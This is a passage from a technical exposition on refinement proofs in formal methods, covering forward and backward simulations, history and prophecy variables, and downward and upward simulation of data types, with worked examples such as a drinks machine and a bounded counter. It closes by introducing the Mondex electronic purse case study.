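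Requiring the inverse to be a refinement mapping prevents the extended system from adding new behaviours. A forward simulation from C to the extended system ensures only that no behaviour disappears. Klarlund and Schneider had defined added history information by a forward simulation alone, and Lynch and Vaandrager observe that adding a variable of that kind may change what an observer sees. In Abadi and Lamport's definition, H3 serves the same purpose as the requirement on the inverse.

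The two definitions of a history variable still differ slightly. H4 requires Cʰ to match each step of C with one step, whereas F2 also allows extra τ steps. Lynch and Vaandrager attribute the difference to the treatment of internal actions and stuttering. Restricting their definition would have removed the difference, but they would then have had to change their other definitions or give up some of the relationships between them.

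For a prover, choosing between a forward simulation and a history variable is mostly a matter of convenience. A forward simulation needs no new variable, while a history variable lets the prover use tools and rules designed for refinement mappings. F1 and F2 do not cover liveness, but after adding a history variable, the prover can handle it by checking condition R4 for the mapping.

### When A is deterministic

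A forward simulation from C to A may not exist even when trace inclusion holds, usually because A makes a choice before C does. This cannot happen if A is deterministic. Lynch and Vaandrager call A deterministic if it has exactly one start state and, from any state, any finite sequence of external actions leads to at most one state. They show that if A is deterministic and every finite trace of C is a trace of A, there is a forward simulation from C to A.

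The relation links s to u if some finite trace β can lead C to s and A to u. For F1, the empty trace can lead C to each of its start states and A to its only start state. For F2, suppose that β can lead C to s and A to u, and that C can step from s to t by a. If a is τ, β can also lead C to t, so the relation already links t to u and A need not move.

If a is external, then β followed by a is a trace of C, and by assumption A has an execution with this trace. After β, that execution must be in state u, because A is deterministic. It then performs a and reaches some state v. This trace therefore leads C to t and A to v, so t has a link to v, as F2 requires.

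Without determinism, A might be in either of two states after β, only one of which permits a. The assumption would guarantee that some execution of A continues with a, but not that this execution passes through u, the state from which F2 requires A to continue.

In the clock example, after n ticks A holds the count n and C holds the lowest bit of n, so this method produces the parity relation without guesswork. In other cases it can produce a relation that is too large or awkward to use, because the definition refers to every possible trace. The theorem guarantees that a suitable relation exists, but a practical proof needs a manageable description of it.

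### When each state has only one past

Sometimes a forward simulation can be reduced to a function. Lynch and Vaandrager call an automaton a forest if exactly one execution leads to each of its states, so that each state determines its entire past. The start states are like roots, and the paths branch but never rejoin. If C is a forest and there is a forward simulation from C to A, there is also a refinement mapping from C to A.

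The proof defines the function f layer by layer, where layer n contains the states that C reaches after exactly n actions. Every state in layer 0 is a start state, so by F1 it has a link to some start state of A, and f maps it to one such state. Once f is defined on layer n, take a state t in layer n + 1, whose only incoming step comes from some state s in layer n. Since s has a link to f(s), by F2 there is a state v that has a link to t and that A can reach from f(s) with the same visible effect as the step from s to t. Let f(t) = v. Every step of C is the only step into its end state, so these choices match every step.

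The argument fails if different paths can lead to the same state. The two-state clock displays 0 both at the start, when k must be 0, and after two ticks, when k must be 2, so no single value of f(0) works for both.

A history variable can separate executions of C that end in the same state. The unfolding of C has the finite executions of C as its states, and each step extends the current execution by one step. The unfolding is a forest, since an execution has only one past, and there is a history relation from C to it. A history variable that records the whole execution is therefore enough to define a refinement mapping to A whenever a forward simulation from C to A exists. Usually a much smaller record is enough. The unfolded clock stores the whole sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, but the mapping to A depends only on the number of ticks.

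When C is a forest, Lynch and Vaandrager suggest trying to restrict a proposed forward simulation to a function, since functions are usually easier to check. If A is also deterministic, the function must send each state of C to the state that A reaches after the same trace.

Lamport proves that adding a history variable that stores all the states so far reduces checking any safety property to checking an invariant. For a simple property, a single bit may be enough. Suppose a variable x must equal 1 at some point before it can equal 2. Let h start as false and become true on the first step taken from a state in which x = 1. The property then holds exactly when "if x = 2, then h is true" is an invariant. In principle, the same method could show that one program satisfies the safety part of another, but Lamport has never seen anyone do this and doubts that an invariant could describe any programs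 except the simplest.

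## When the abstract system chooses earlier: backward simulation and prophecy variables

A drinks machine sells tea and coffee. In the concrete system C, the customer inserts a coin and then takes either drink. C has two states, idle and paid. The action *coin* leads from idle to paid, and the actions *tea* and *coffee* each lead from paid back to idle.

The abstract system A chooses the drink as soon as it receives the coin. It has three states: idle, tea-only and coffee-only. *coin* may lead from idle to either of the other two. The only step from tea-only is *tea*, the only step from coffee-only is *coffee*, and both steps return to idle.

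The two machines have the same traces. Coins alternate with drinks, the drinks come in any order, and the sequence may end at any point or go on forever. Each machine therefore implements the other. A refinement mapping is enough to prove that A implements C. It sends idle to idle and both of A's other states to paid. Proving that C implements A is harder because A chooses the drink before C does.

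A customer could tell the machines apart, since A may refuse coffee after taking a coin and C never does. Traces don't show this difference because they record only the actions that occur. Lynch and Vaandrager mention simulation rules for a stricter comparison that includes refusals. These rules have extra clauses about the actions available in related states.

### Why every forward simulation fails

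Suppose there were a forward simulation from C to A. By F1, C's idle state must be linked to A's idle state, which is A's only start state. When C accepts a coin, F2 requires a link from paid to tea-only or coffee-only. If the link is to tea-only, F2 fails when C serves coffee, because A has no *coffee* step from tea-only, and a link to coffee-only fails in the same way when C serves tea. Linking paid to both states does not help, since F2 must hold for every linked state.

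A refinement mapping is a special case of a forward simulation, so no refinement mapping exists either. Adding a history variable doesn't help, because it provides only the power of a forward simulation, and a record of past sales doesn't show what the next customer will want.

Hesselink's *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (2018) reduces the same pattern to five numbered states. Both systems start at 4 and end at 0 or 1. The concrete system always passes through 2, while the abstract one passes through 2 on its way to 0 and through 3 on its way to 1. Hesselink writes that a simulation "needs prescience" to choose between the abstract states 2 and 3 when the concrete system is at 2.

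### Matching steps from the end

The choice is easy for someone who looks at a completed sale and works backwards. If the customer took coffee, A must have been in coffee-only. A backward simulation from C to A, in Lynch and Vaandrager's definition, is a relation between their states such that:

- **B1.** Every state of C has a link to at least one state of A.
- **B2.** If a start state of C has a link to a state u of A, then u is a start state of A.
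- **B3.** If C can step from s to t by an action a, and t has a link to v, then s has a link to some state u from which A can reach v with the same visible effect.

B1 says that the relation is total. B3 reverses the order of F2, which starts from an earlier state u and asks for a later state v. (In compiler verification, "backward simulation" has a different meaning, which concerns which of two programs must match the other.)

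For the drinks machine, link C's idle state to A's idle state, and link paid to both tea-only and coffee-only. B1 holds because both states of C have links. B2 holds because C's start state has a link only to A's start state. B3 requires four checks, one for each step of C and each state of A linked to the end of that step:

| Step of C | Later state of A | Earlier state of A |
|---|---|---|
| *coin*, from idle to paid | tea-only | idle |
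| *coin*, from idle to paid | coffee-only | idle |
| *tea*, from paid to idle | idle | tea-only |
| *coffee*, from paid to idle | idle | coffee-only |

In each row, A can move from the earlier state to the later one by the same action, and the earlier state is linked to the state where C's step began. The forward simulation failed on the last two rows because an earlier step had already fixed A's state. In the backward simulation, the prover may pick whichever linked state fits the drink.

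### Soundness for finite traces

To see why a backward simulation implies inclusion of finite traces, take a finite execution s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ of C. By B1, sₙ is linked to some state uₙ of A. By B3, sₙ₋₁ is linked to a state uₙ₋₁ from which A can reach uₙ with the same visible effect as aₙ. Repeating this step leads back to a state u₀ linked to s₀, and by B2, u₀ is a start state. The matching moves from u₀ to uₙ form an execution of A with the same trace.

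For the trace "coin, coffee", the argument starts from A's idle state and goes back over *coffee* to the coffee-only state, then over *coin* to idle.

B2 requires every state linked to a start state to be a start state itself, whereas F1 requires this of only one. This is because in a forward proof we choose the state in which A starts, but in a backward proof we have to accept whichever state we reach. The parity relation between the two clocks in the previous section fails B2 because it links the display 0 to every even count, and only the count 0 is a start state. B1 is also necessary, because the empty relation satisfies B2 and B3 for any two systems.

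No other relation is a backward simulation for the clocks. Lynch and Vaandrager show that if A is deterministic and every state of C is reachable, a backward simulation can link each state of C to only one state of A. Suppose it linked a state s to both u and v, and that C reaches s by a trace β. Then A would have an execution with trace β ending in u and another ending in v. Because A is deterministic, it has only one start state, and β leads from there to at most one state, so u and v are the same. Any backward simulation for the clocks would therefore be a refinement mapping, and no refinement mapping exists for them. The clocks need a forward simulation and the drinks machine needs a backward one, so neither method can replace the other.

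### Infinite traces and König's lemma

An infinite execution has no last state to work back from. The prover can apply the finite argument to each prefix, but the resulting executions of A may disagree. After one coin, the execution of A may end in coffee-only. If the customer then takes tea, the execution for the longer prefix must pass through tea-only instead. The forward construction avoids this problem because it extends the execution without changing earlier steps.

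Lynch and Vaandrager therefore require the relation to be image-finite, meaning each state of C is linked to only finitely many states of A. Given an infinite execution s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, … of C, they draw a graph whose nodes are the pairs (u, i) where u is a state of A linked to sᵢ. An arrow leads from (u, i) to (v, i + 1) if A can get from u to v with the same visible effect as aᵢ₊₁.

By B1, every level has at least one node, so the graph is infinite. By B3, every node above level 0 has an arrow coming in from the level below, so each node is reachable from level 0. Image-finiteness ensures that each level has finitely many nodes, so each node has finitely many outgoing arrows. By König's lemma, the graph contains an infinite path from level 0. This path begins in a start state of A by B2, and the moves along it form an execution of A with the same trace as the execution of C.

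Suppose the drinks machine's trace begins "coin, tea, coin, coffee". Level 0 contains idle, and level 1 contains tea-only and coffee-only. The next action is *tea*, so tea-only has an arrow to idle on level 2 and coffee-only is a dead end. On level 3, tea-only is the dead end because the next action is *coffee*. An infinite path avoids every dead end, so it passes through the right state after each coin.

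### Two chains that show why finiteness matters

The two counting systems from the first section show what can go wrong with infinitely many links. C counts up from 0 forever, A starts at any number and counts down to 0, and every step in both is the action *a*.

The relation that links every state of C to every state of A is a backward simulation. B1 clearly holds, and B2 holds because every state of A is a start state. For B3, if C steps from n to n + 1 and n + 1 is linked to v, then A can reach v from v + 1 by the action *a*, and n is linked to v + 1. Every finite trace of C is therefore a trace of A. In the graph for C's infinite execution, however, every level has infinitely many nodes. A path that begins at (v, 0) ends after v arrows, so there are paths of every finite length but no infinite path.

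Choosing a smaller relation would not help. By B1, state n of C must be linked to some number v. Applying B3 n times then links state 0 to v + n. Since n can be as large as we like, state 0 must be linked to infinitely many numbers.

Image-finiteness often needs no separate check. If every state of C is reachable and A has finite invisible nondeterminism, then any backward simulation from C to A is image-finite. Take a trace that leads C to a state s. Working back along it shows that the same trace can lead A to every state that the simulation links to s. By assumption, the trace can lead A to only finitely many states.

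Bengt Jonsson found a weaker condition that is also enough: every infinite execution of C must pass infinitely often through states with finitely many links. If the machine offered infinitely many drinks, with one abstract state for each, the paid state would have infinitely many links, but idle would still have only one, and every infinite execution would keep returning to idle. Lynch and Vaandrager decided against this condition because it refers to whole executions, which simulations are meant to avoid reasoning about. Hesselink builds a version of Jonsson's condition into his definition.

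### Prophecy variables

Abadi and Lamport say that the first example they saw for which history variables were not enough was Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing's concurrent queue. They add to C a prophecy variable, an internal variable p that predicts the future, so that the prover can still use a refinement mapping.

In the simple form of the definition, the extended system Cᵖ must meet six conditions:

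- **P1.** Every state of Cᵖ is a pair (s, p), where s is a state of C and p is an extra internal component.
- **P2.** A state (s, p) of Cᵖ is an initial state exactly when s is an initial state of C.
- **P3.** If Cᵖ can step from (s, p) to (t, p′), then either C can step from s to t, or s = t.
- **P4.** If C can step from s to t, and (t, p′) is a state of Cᵖ, then there is a value p such that Cᵖ can step from (s, p) to (t, p′).
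- **P5.** A sequence of states satisfies the supplementary property of Cᵖ exactly when the same sequence without p satisfies that of C.
- **P6.** For every state s of C, there is at least one value p such that (s, p) is a state of Cᵖ, and there are only finitely many.

P1, P3 and P5 are the same as H1, H3 and H5 for history variables. P4 is H4 with time reversed, since it starts with the later value and requires an earlier one to exist. In *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables*, Merz (2017) writes that a history variable satisfies h′ = f(h), so the old value determines the new one, while a prophecy variable satisfies p = f(p′). The variable p has a finite set of permitted values instead of an initial value.

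P2 is stricter than H2, which requires only that a history variable h have at least one suitable initial value for each initial state of C. For a prophecy variable, every prediction that Cᵖ permits in an initial state of C must be a possible initial prediction. As with B2, this is because the proof works backwards, so the first prediction cannot be chosen.

Adding the prophecy variable p is sound, meaning that C and Cᵖ have the same visible behaviours. As with a history variable, dropping p from any behaviour of Cᵖ gives a behaviour of C with the same external part. For the converse, we relate each state s of C to all states (s, p) of Cᵖ. This relation is total and image-finite by P6, and it satisfies B2 by P2 and B3 by P4. By König's lemma, each behaviour of C therefore has a matching sequence of predictions, and P5 ensures that the extended behaviour meets the liveness requirements.

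Abadi and Lamport also give more general versions of P2 and P4, under which a prophecy variable may add stuttering steps.

### A counter that stops somewhere from 0 to 9

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the conditions with a counter. The visible number i starts at 0. C repeatedly adds 1 until i reaches 9, but it may stop earlier. An internal Boolean variable, which we call *done*, starts as false and becomes true when C stops.

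Now suppose A chooses the final number at the start and keeps an internal count k of the remaining additions. C implements A, but no refinement mapping exists. In its initial state, C may still stop at any of ten numbers, so the state does not determine k.

The prophecy variable p predicts the number of additions that remain. While *done* is false, p may have any value from 0 to 9 − i. Once *done* is true, p is 0. Each addition lowers p by 1, and C can set *done* to true only when p = 0. With states written as (i, *done*, p), a run that stops at 3 is

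(0, false, 3), (1, false, 2), (2, false, 1), (3, false, 0), (3, true, 0).

Setting k to p gives a refinement mapping from Cᵖ to A. The last step changes only *done*, so it maps to a stuttering step.

Conditions P1 to P3 follow directly from these rules. For P4, suppose C goes from 5 to 6 and the prediction afterwards is 2. The prediction before the step must have been 3, which is permitted because an addition leaves i + p unchanged, so the sum stays at most 9. When C stops, the prediction is 0 before and after the step. P5 holds if neither system has a liveness requirement. For P6, there are 10 − i possible predictions while *done* is false and one when it is true.

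P6 holds only if C's state space is limited to the numbers from 0 to 9. Abadi and Lamport's printed definition allows i to be any natural number, so it includes unreachable states, such as i = 12, that have no permitted prediction.

The extended counter does not satisfy H4, because C can step from i = 6 to 7 but Cᵖ cannot do so from (6, false, 0). A prophecy variable may block a step like this, which a history variable must never do, because some other prediction at 6 permits the step.

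Since state machines may always stutter, C may also stay at 2 forever without setting *done* to true. The prediction is therefore only an upper limit on the number of further additions. If C's supplementary property requires *done* to become true eventually, then by P5 the same requirement applies to Cᵖ, and the prediction is exact.

A single prediction can also cover several choices. In an example from the second section, A picks ten values before displaying any of them, while C picks each value only when displaying it. If the values are decimal digits, p can be the list of digits still to come. There are 10¹⁰ such lists at the start and 10¹⁰⁻ᵐ after m digits. To satisfy P4, the earlier prediction can be the digit just displayed followed by the later list. If the values could be any integers, there would be infinitely many lists and P6 would fail.

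### When a prediction has no limit

P6 would also fail if the counter could stop at any natural number, and p would then rule out the behaviour in which C counts forever. Hesselink's "unsound doomsday prophet" is a similar example. A counter cycles from 0 to 12 forever. The extended system adds a natural number k, which starts at any value and falls by one whenever the counter moves, so its initial value predicts when the counter will stop.

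The relation between the two systems meets all his conditions for a backward simulation except finiteness. The counter has to keep moving forever, but k cannot keep falling forever, so the extended system has no behaviours.

Limiting the initial value of k to numbers below 1000 does not repair the proof. Each state would then permit only finitely many predictions, but a step that ends with k = 999 would have to begin with k = 1000, which the limit excludes. That step would therefore lack the matching earlier state that every step must have.

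The problem can arise in practical systems too. Hesselink considers a database in which p would have to predict the sequence number of a transaction. A specification should allow the database to keep working indefinitely, so it cannot limit the number of transactions, even though a computer's storage is finite.

### A prediction does not control the system

Cᵖ is used only in the proof, so nobody has to build a device that can predict its own future. Merz likewise points out that the extended specification need not be implementable. The actual counter can either stop or continue at each number, and p has no effect on which it does. If it stops at 3, the proof matches that behaviour with a behaviour of Cᵖ in which p starts at 3, and if it stops at 7, with a different one in which p starts at 7.

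Lamport and Merz use a newer kind of prophecy variable in an example of a prediction that can never come true. A number x starts at 0 and can only increase by 1. The prediction p is either "go", which permits the next increase, or "stop", which permits only stuttering steps from then on. If the original system may halt, predicting "stop" adds nothing, because x could already stay the same forever. If x must keep increasing, no behaviour of the extended system contains "stop", because that would violate the liveness requirement.

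Lamport and Merz treat a specification as a condition that a complete behaviour either satisfies or does not. The second case seems strange if one instead thinks of a specification as a procedure that generates behaviours one step at a time, because such a procedure could choose "stop" and then get stuck. They concede that the extended specification is weird, since its state machine permits finite runs that cannot be extended to complete behaviours. They would rarely accept this in the specification of a real system, but it does no harm in one used only to verify another.

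Finding a suitable p is still difficult in practice. Lamport and Merz report that defining the original kind of prophecy variable was hard even in simple examples, and that they never managed it for a realistic one. This led them to devise new rules.

### The equivalence of the two methods

Backward simulations and prophecy variables are related in the same way as forward simulations and history variables. Lynch and Vaandrager define a prophecy relation as a backward simulation whose inverse is a refinement mapping. It formalises adding a prophecy variable p by relating each state s to the extended states (s, p). They call the variable bounded if this relation is image-finite.

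An image-finite backward simulation from C to A exists if and only if one can add a bounded prophecy variable to C and then find a refinement mapping from the extended system to A.

To turn a backward simulation into a prophecy variable, we build a system M of linked pairs (s, u) in the same way as for history variables. B1 to B3 ensure that the relation linking each s to all its pairs (s, u) is a backward simulation. This relation has as many links from each s as the original. As before, projecting each pair onto its two components gives refinement mappings from M to C and to A.

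For the drinks machine, M has the states (idle, idle), (paid, tea-only) and (paid, coffee-only). The second component of a paid state predicts which drink the customer will take. M is a copy of A, so the refinement mapping to A is immediate.

We prove the other half of the theorem by combining the prophecy relation with the refinement mapping. Both are image-finite backward simulations, and so is their combination. The theorem still holds without the finiteness requirement, but both methods then establish only inclusion of finite traces.

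Backward simulation and prophecy variables arose separately. He, Hoare and Sanders used a form of backward simulation for data types in 1986, two years before Abadi and Lamport's paper. Hesselink notes that neither paper cites the other and that their bibliographies have no entry in common. Lynch and Vaandrager credit several earlier authors with noticing the connection, but believe they were the first to state it exactly for transition systems in general.

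### Where the symmetry between past and future breaks

A backward simulation is not exactly a forward simulation with time reversed, because every execution has a first state but an infinite execution has no last one. A forward proof can therefore always begin at the first state, and needs neither totality nor finiteness. A backward proof must be able to begin at any state C might reach, so it needs B1. For infinite executions it also needs König's lemma, and therefore a finiteness condition. This difference does not arise in classical automata theory, which considers only finite executions from a start state to a final state.

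The conditions that guarantee a forward or backward simulation retain some of the symmetry between the two. Suppose, as in the previous section, that every finite trace of C is a trace of A. Then a forward simulation exists if A is deterministic, and a backward simulation exists if C is a forest.

Lynch and Vaandrager construct the backward simulation from the unique trace β that leads C to a state s. They link s to every state that A can reach by an execution with trace β, provided that no shorter prefix of the execution has the same trace. This condition excludes executions that end with unnecessary τ steps, so a start state of C, whose trace is empty, is linked only to start states of A, as B2 requires. If C performs an external action a from s, the trace becomes β followed by a. Every execution of A used to link the new state has a shortest prefix with trace β, which ends in the earlier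 state that B3 requires. If C performs τ, the trace does not change and A can stay where it is.

Invariants also work differently in the two directions. In a forward proof, the prover may assume without further checks that the current states of C and A satisfy their invariants, because a step from a reachable state always leads to a reachable state. A step backwards from a reachable state may lead to an unreachable one, so if a backward proof relies on an invariant of A, the prover must show that each earlier state chosen for B3 satisfies it. B1 also becomes stronger, requiring every state of C that satisfies C's invariant to be linked to at least one state of A that satisfies A's.

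## Data types called by programs: downward and upward simulation

An automaton runs on its own, but a data type, such as a queue in a software library, does nothing until a program calls one of its operations. The program has access only to the results of these operations, not to how the data type stores its contents. He Jifeng and colleagues therefore define refinement in terms of programs. A concrete data type C refines an abstract data type A if every program that uses C gives only results it could also have given using A.

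In their model, a data type consists of a set of internal values, an initialisation, a family of operations and a finalisation. The initialisation leads from the program's own variables, called the global state, to an internal value. Each operation leads from one internal value to another, and the finalisation leads back to the global state. Each of these steps is a relation, so it may have several possible outcomes. A and C may store different things, but they have the same global states and operation names.

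Relational composition, written with a semicolon, means doing one thing and then another. R ; S links x to z if there is some y such that R links x to y and S links y to z. Let AI and AF be A's initialisation and finalisation, and CI and CF those of C. For any program P, let P_A be the version that calls A's operations and P_C the version that calls C's. Then C refines A if, for every P,

CI ; P_C ; CF ⊆ AI ; P_A ; AF,

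where ⊆ means that every pair in the left-hand relation is also in the right-hand one. For now, we assume that every operation is total, which means that it has at least one outcome from every value.

### Three inclusions for each simulation

There are infinitely many programs, so nobody can check them one by one. He and colleagues replace this task with a few checks on the data types themselves. A downward simulation is a relation R from A's values to C's, and an upward simulation is a relation S from C's values to A's. They must satisfy these inclusions, where Aᵢ and Cᵢ are the two versions of the same operation:

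| Part of the data type | Downward simulation | Upward simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | CI ⊆ AI ; R | CI ; S ⊆ AI |
| Each operation | R ; Cᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ ; R | Cᵢ ; S ⊆ S ; Aᵢ |
| Finalisation | R ; CF ⊆ AF | CF ⊆ S ; AF |

Downward simulation corresponds to forward simulation, with the relation written in the opposite direction. If R links u to s and Cᵢ leads from s to t, then R ; Cᵢ links u to t, so Aᵢ ; R must also link u to t. Aᵢ must therefore lead from u to some v that R links to t, as in condition F2. The initialisation inclusion corresponds to F1. The finalisation inclusion has no counterpart in forward simulation, because automata have no final results. It requires that if R links u to s, A can return from u anything that C can return from s.

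Upward simulation corresponds to backward simulation. Its inclusions for initialisation and operations correspond to B2 and B3. The finalisation inclusion implies B1 because C can return some result from every value s, and S must then link s to a value from which A can return the same result. He and colleagues also require S to be finitary, which plays the same role as image-finiteness.

### Why the inclusions are enough

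For a program that calls one operation, the proof for downward simulation takes three steps:

CI ; Cᵢ ; CF ⊆ AI ; R ; Cᵢ ; CF ⊆ AI ; Aᵢ ; R ; CF ⊆ AI ; Aᵢ ; AF.

Each step uses one of the inclusions. R enters at the initialisation, moves to the right past the operation, and disappears at the finalisation. In an upward simulation, S enters at the finalisation and moves to the left.

We prove the result for longer programs by induction on their structure. For downward simulation, we show that R ; P_C ⊆ P_A ; R for every program P. If this inclusion holds for P and for Q, it holds for P followed by Q, because we can apply the inclusion for P and then the one for Q. It also holds for a program that may choose between P and Q, because each outcome comes from one of them.

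Recursion is harder because He and colleagues treat a recursive program as the limit of a series of approximations. In an upward simulation, each approximation might need a different abstract starting value. If there are finitely many candidates, one of them works for all the approximations. In *Incompleteness of Relational Simulations in the Blocking Paradigm*, Boiten and Derrick (2010) note that unbounded nondeterminism makes upward simulation unsound only when programs contain loops or recursion.

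De Roever's *Data Refinement* describes four ways to relate a concrete operation to an abstract one. Only two of them, downward and upward simulation, automatically extend from single operations to sequences. One of the others requires only that each concrete step from s to t match an abstract step from some value linked to s to some value linked to t. The abstract step that matches one concrete step might then end at a different value from the one where the next abstract step begins.

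### A bag, a sum and a count

Suppose A stores a bag of integers, a collection that may contain the same number more than once. C stores only their sum s and count n, as a pair (s, n). Both start empty and have an operation add(x) for each integer x. The operation mean writes the average to a result variable, which the finalisation returns to the program. We let mean write 0 if the bag is empty, so that the operation is total.

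Hoare's 1972 method needs an abstraction function f from C's values to A's. No such function exists here because one value of C can stand for several values of A. For example, (1, 2) stands for both {3, −2} and {0, 1}. The same problem arose when the concrete averaging system kept only a total and a count.

VDM, a development method that adopted Hoare's approach, treats this as a fault in the specification. It requires any two abstract values to be distinguishable by some sequence of operations, but no sequence of add and mean can distinguish {3, −2} from {0, 1}. He and colleagues drop this requirement, so the specifier can keep the bag.

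As in the forward simulation for the averaging systems, we can instead use a relation R that links a bag to (s, n) if the bag's sum is s, its size is n, and the result variables agree. R links the empty bag to (0, 0), add(x) changes the sum and the count in the same way in both types, and mean writes the same value in both, so the finalisations return equal results. R is therefore a downward simulation, and C refines A.

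### Calculating the concrete operation

So far we have guessed C's version of add and then checked it. He and colleagues also give a formula that calculates the weakest permitted version, which is the one that leaves the implementer the most freedom. It uses an operation on relations, written Q/P, which is the largest relation X such that P ; X ⊆ Q. The inclusion for operations then becomes

Cᵢ ⊆ (Aᵢ ; R)/R.

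This means that Cᵢ may lead from c to c′ only if, for every abstract value a linked to c, Aᵢ leads from a to some value linked to c′.

In our example, add(x) may lead from (s, n) to (s′, n′) only if adding x to every bag with sum s and size n gives a bag with sum s′ and size n′. For (1, 2) and x = 5, the bag {3, −2} becomes {3, −2, 5} and {0, 1} becomes {0, 1, 5}. Both results have sum 6 and size 3, as does the result for every other bag with sum 1 and size 2, so C must move to (6, 3).

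The pair (5, 0) has no link to any bag, because an empty bag cannot have sum 5. The condition is then vacuous and permits any outcome. The weakest permitted add(x) is therefore:

- if n ≥ 1, or if s = n = 0, then s′ = s + x and n′ = n + 1, and the result variable stays the same;
- otherwise, any outcome is allowed.

An implementer can use the first rule everywhere. The calculation excludes the impossible pairs without a separate invariant, because R already contains the information an invariant would supply.

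The formula can also show that C stores too little. Suppose we add an operation pick, which writes any member of a nonempty bag to the result variable. From (1, 2), C could write only a number that belongs to every bag with sum 1 and size 2. No such number exists, since {3, −2} and {0, 1} have no member in common. The formula therefore permits no outcome, so C would need to store more than a sum and a count.

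He Jifeng and colleagues give a similar formula for upward simulation. In *Prespecification in data refinement*, Hoare, He and Sanders present the two calculations as methods in their own right and prove them sound and jointly complete.

### How the two simulations combine

Downward simulation fails when A makes a choice earlier than C, as forward simulation did for the drinks machine. In De Roever's example, a program calls two operations in turn. A's first operation leads from a₀ to either a₁ or a₂. Its second leads from a₁ to a₃, which gives one result, and from a₂ to a₄, which gives another. C's first operation leads only to c₁, and its second can give either result from c₁.

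Jifeng He and colleagues prove that downward and upward simulation are jointly complete. If C refines A, there is an intermediate data type B such that an upward simulation proves that B refines A and a downward simulation proves that C refines B. The theorem assumes bounded nondeterminism.

The values of B are sets of A's values. Each operation of B takes a set X to the set of all values that A's corresponding operation can reach from members of X. From a set X, B's finalisation may return anything that A's finalisation can return from some member of X. B therefore postpones every choice until the finalisation and is deterministic before then.

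The upward simulation from B to A links each set to its members. To check the inclusion for operations, suppose B moves from X to Y and v is a member of Y. By the definition of Y, A can reach v from some member u of X, so the inclusion holds.

Because B is deterministic, the downward simulation can be defined like the forward simulation for a deterministic automaton. It links a set X to a value c of C if some sequence of operations, starting from the same global state, can lead B to X and C to c. Only the finalisation needs a new argument. If C can return a result g from c, then A can return g after the same operations, because C refines A. B can therefore return g too, and it must do so from X, since it can only be in X at that point.

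In de Roever's example, B moves from {a₀} to {a₁, a₂} and then to {a₃, a₄}, from which it can return either result. The value c₁ corresponds to {a₁, a₂}, so the simulation no longer requires a choice between a₁ and a₂. If A is deterministic, B is unnecessary and downward simulation alone is enough.

### One rule instead of two

Gardiner and Morgan later found a single rule that is complete on its own. They replaced relations with predicate transformers, which de Roever and Engelhardt (2010), in *Refinement Calculus*, describe as monotone functions from sets of states to sets of states. An operation Aᵢ becomes a function that takes a set α of acceptable outcomes. It returns wp(Aᵢ, α), the set of values from which Aᵢ is certain to end in α. (The letters stand for "weakest precondition".)

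The connection between the two data types is also a function of this kind. It takes a set α of abstract values and returns a set rep(α) of concrete values. For each operation, the prover shows that, for every α,

rep(wp(Aᵢ, α)) ⊆ wp(Cᵢ, rep(α)).

There are similar conditions for the initialisation and the finalisation.

Both simulations are special cases of this rule. For a downward simulation, rep(α) contains the concrete values linked to at least one member of α. For an upward simulation, it contains the concrete values whose links all lead to members of α. A proof that uses both simulations also gives a single function, in which rep(α) contains the concrete values linked to at least one subset of α. The rule can therefore express the two-stage proof without a separate data type B. Derrick (2000), in *A single complete refinement rule for Z*, adapted the idea of a single rule to Z, a specification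 language based on set theory.

### Operations that are undefined in some states

It would be more natural to leave the mean of an empty bag undefined than to set it to 0. The specifier must then decide what happens if a program calls mean anyway, and Boiten and Derrick distinguish two main readings:

- **Non-blocking.** The operation has a precondition, and if a program calls it when the precondition is false, anything may happen.
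- **Blocking.** The operation has a guard, and it cannot take place when the guard is false.

Suppose C's mean returns 0 when nothing has been added. C is correct under the non-blocking reading, since A allows any outcome for the mean of an empty bag, but incorrect under the blocking reading, since A blocks the operation in that case. Under both readings, C's mean must work whenever the bag is not empty.

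To obtain simulation rules for these readings, one can make every operation total by adding an error value, ⊥. An undefined operation may lead to any value, including ⊥, under the non-blocking reading, but only to ⊥ under the blocking reading. One then applies the rules for total operations and eliminates ⊥ from the resulting conditions.

Both readings add an applicability condition to downward simulation: if R links u to s and Aᵢ is defined at u, then Cᵢ must be defined at s. Under the non-blocking reading, the prover only needs to compare outcomes where Aᵢ is defined.

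A third approach adds no error value and applies the original inclusions to the partial operations. This amounts to the trace inclusion that Lynch and Vaandrager study, and it allows C to refuse operations that A would perform.

### A refinement that blocking simulations cannot prove

Bolton, Davies and Woodcock stated in 1999 that the two simulations are jointly complete under the blocking reading. Boiten and Derrick disprove this with an example adapted from Reeves and Streader, in which the data types A and C have a single operation, b. On the first call of b, A chooses between a path that allows one call in total and a path that allows three. C has the same two paths and a third that allows two calls.

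A program can observe only whether its calls succeed or end in an error. C refines A because, with either data type, one call always succeeds, two or three calls may succeed or fail, and four or more always fail.

To show that no chain of blocking simulations can prove this, Boiten and Derrick use a stricter notion called failures refinement, which also compares the operations that a system can refuse after each sequence of calls. Its simulation rules are sound, and with only one operation they are the same as the blocking rules, so a chain of blocking simulations from A to C would also prove failures refinement. But C can refuse a third call after two successful ones, and A cannot, because only A's longer path allows two calls and that path also allows a third.

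The 1999 proof fails because of the intermediate data type B. After two calls, A may have reached an ordinary value or ⊥, so B holds a set that contains both. The finalisation may then report either success or an error. No value of a data type with blocking operations behaves like this, so B is not a legitimate data type of that kind. Under the non-blocking reading, an undefined operation may lead anywhere, so a set that contains ⊥ contains every value. This avoids the problem, and the two simulations remain jointly complete.

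*Guarded operations, refinement and simulation* (Reeves and Streader, 2009) restores completeness by allowing data types whose operations refer to ⊥ explicitly, which makes B legitimate. Reeves and Streader checked their theorems with the proof assistant Isabelle. Another solution is to build the sets for both A and C and compare them directly, as in Derrick's single rule. The sets are then only part of a calculation, so they do not have to form a data type. Reeves and Streader warn that this comparison may be harder to carry out than a proof with a simulation designed by hand.

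Boiten and Derrick suggest using failures refinement instead, because its simulation rules are sound and jointly complete. This changes which implementations count as correct. In their example, C would no longer refine A.

### The electronic purse

In the 1990s, part of the National Westminster Bank developed Mondex, an electronic cash system in which smartcards stored money and transferred it to each other without contacting a bank. The developers wanted Mondex certified at E6, the highest level of the ITSEC security standard, which required a formal proof that the design met its security policy. *An Electronic Purse* (Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock, 2000) gives a reduced version of the specification and proof.

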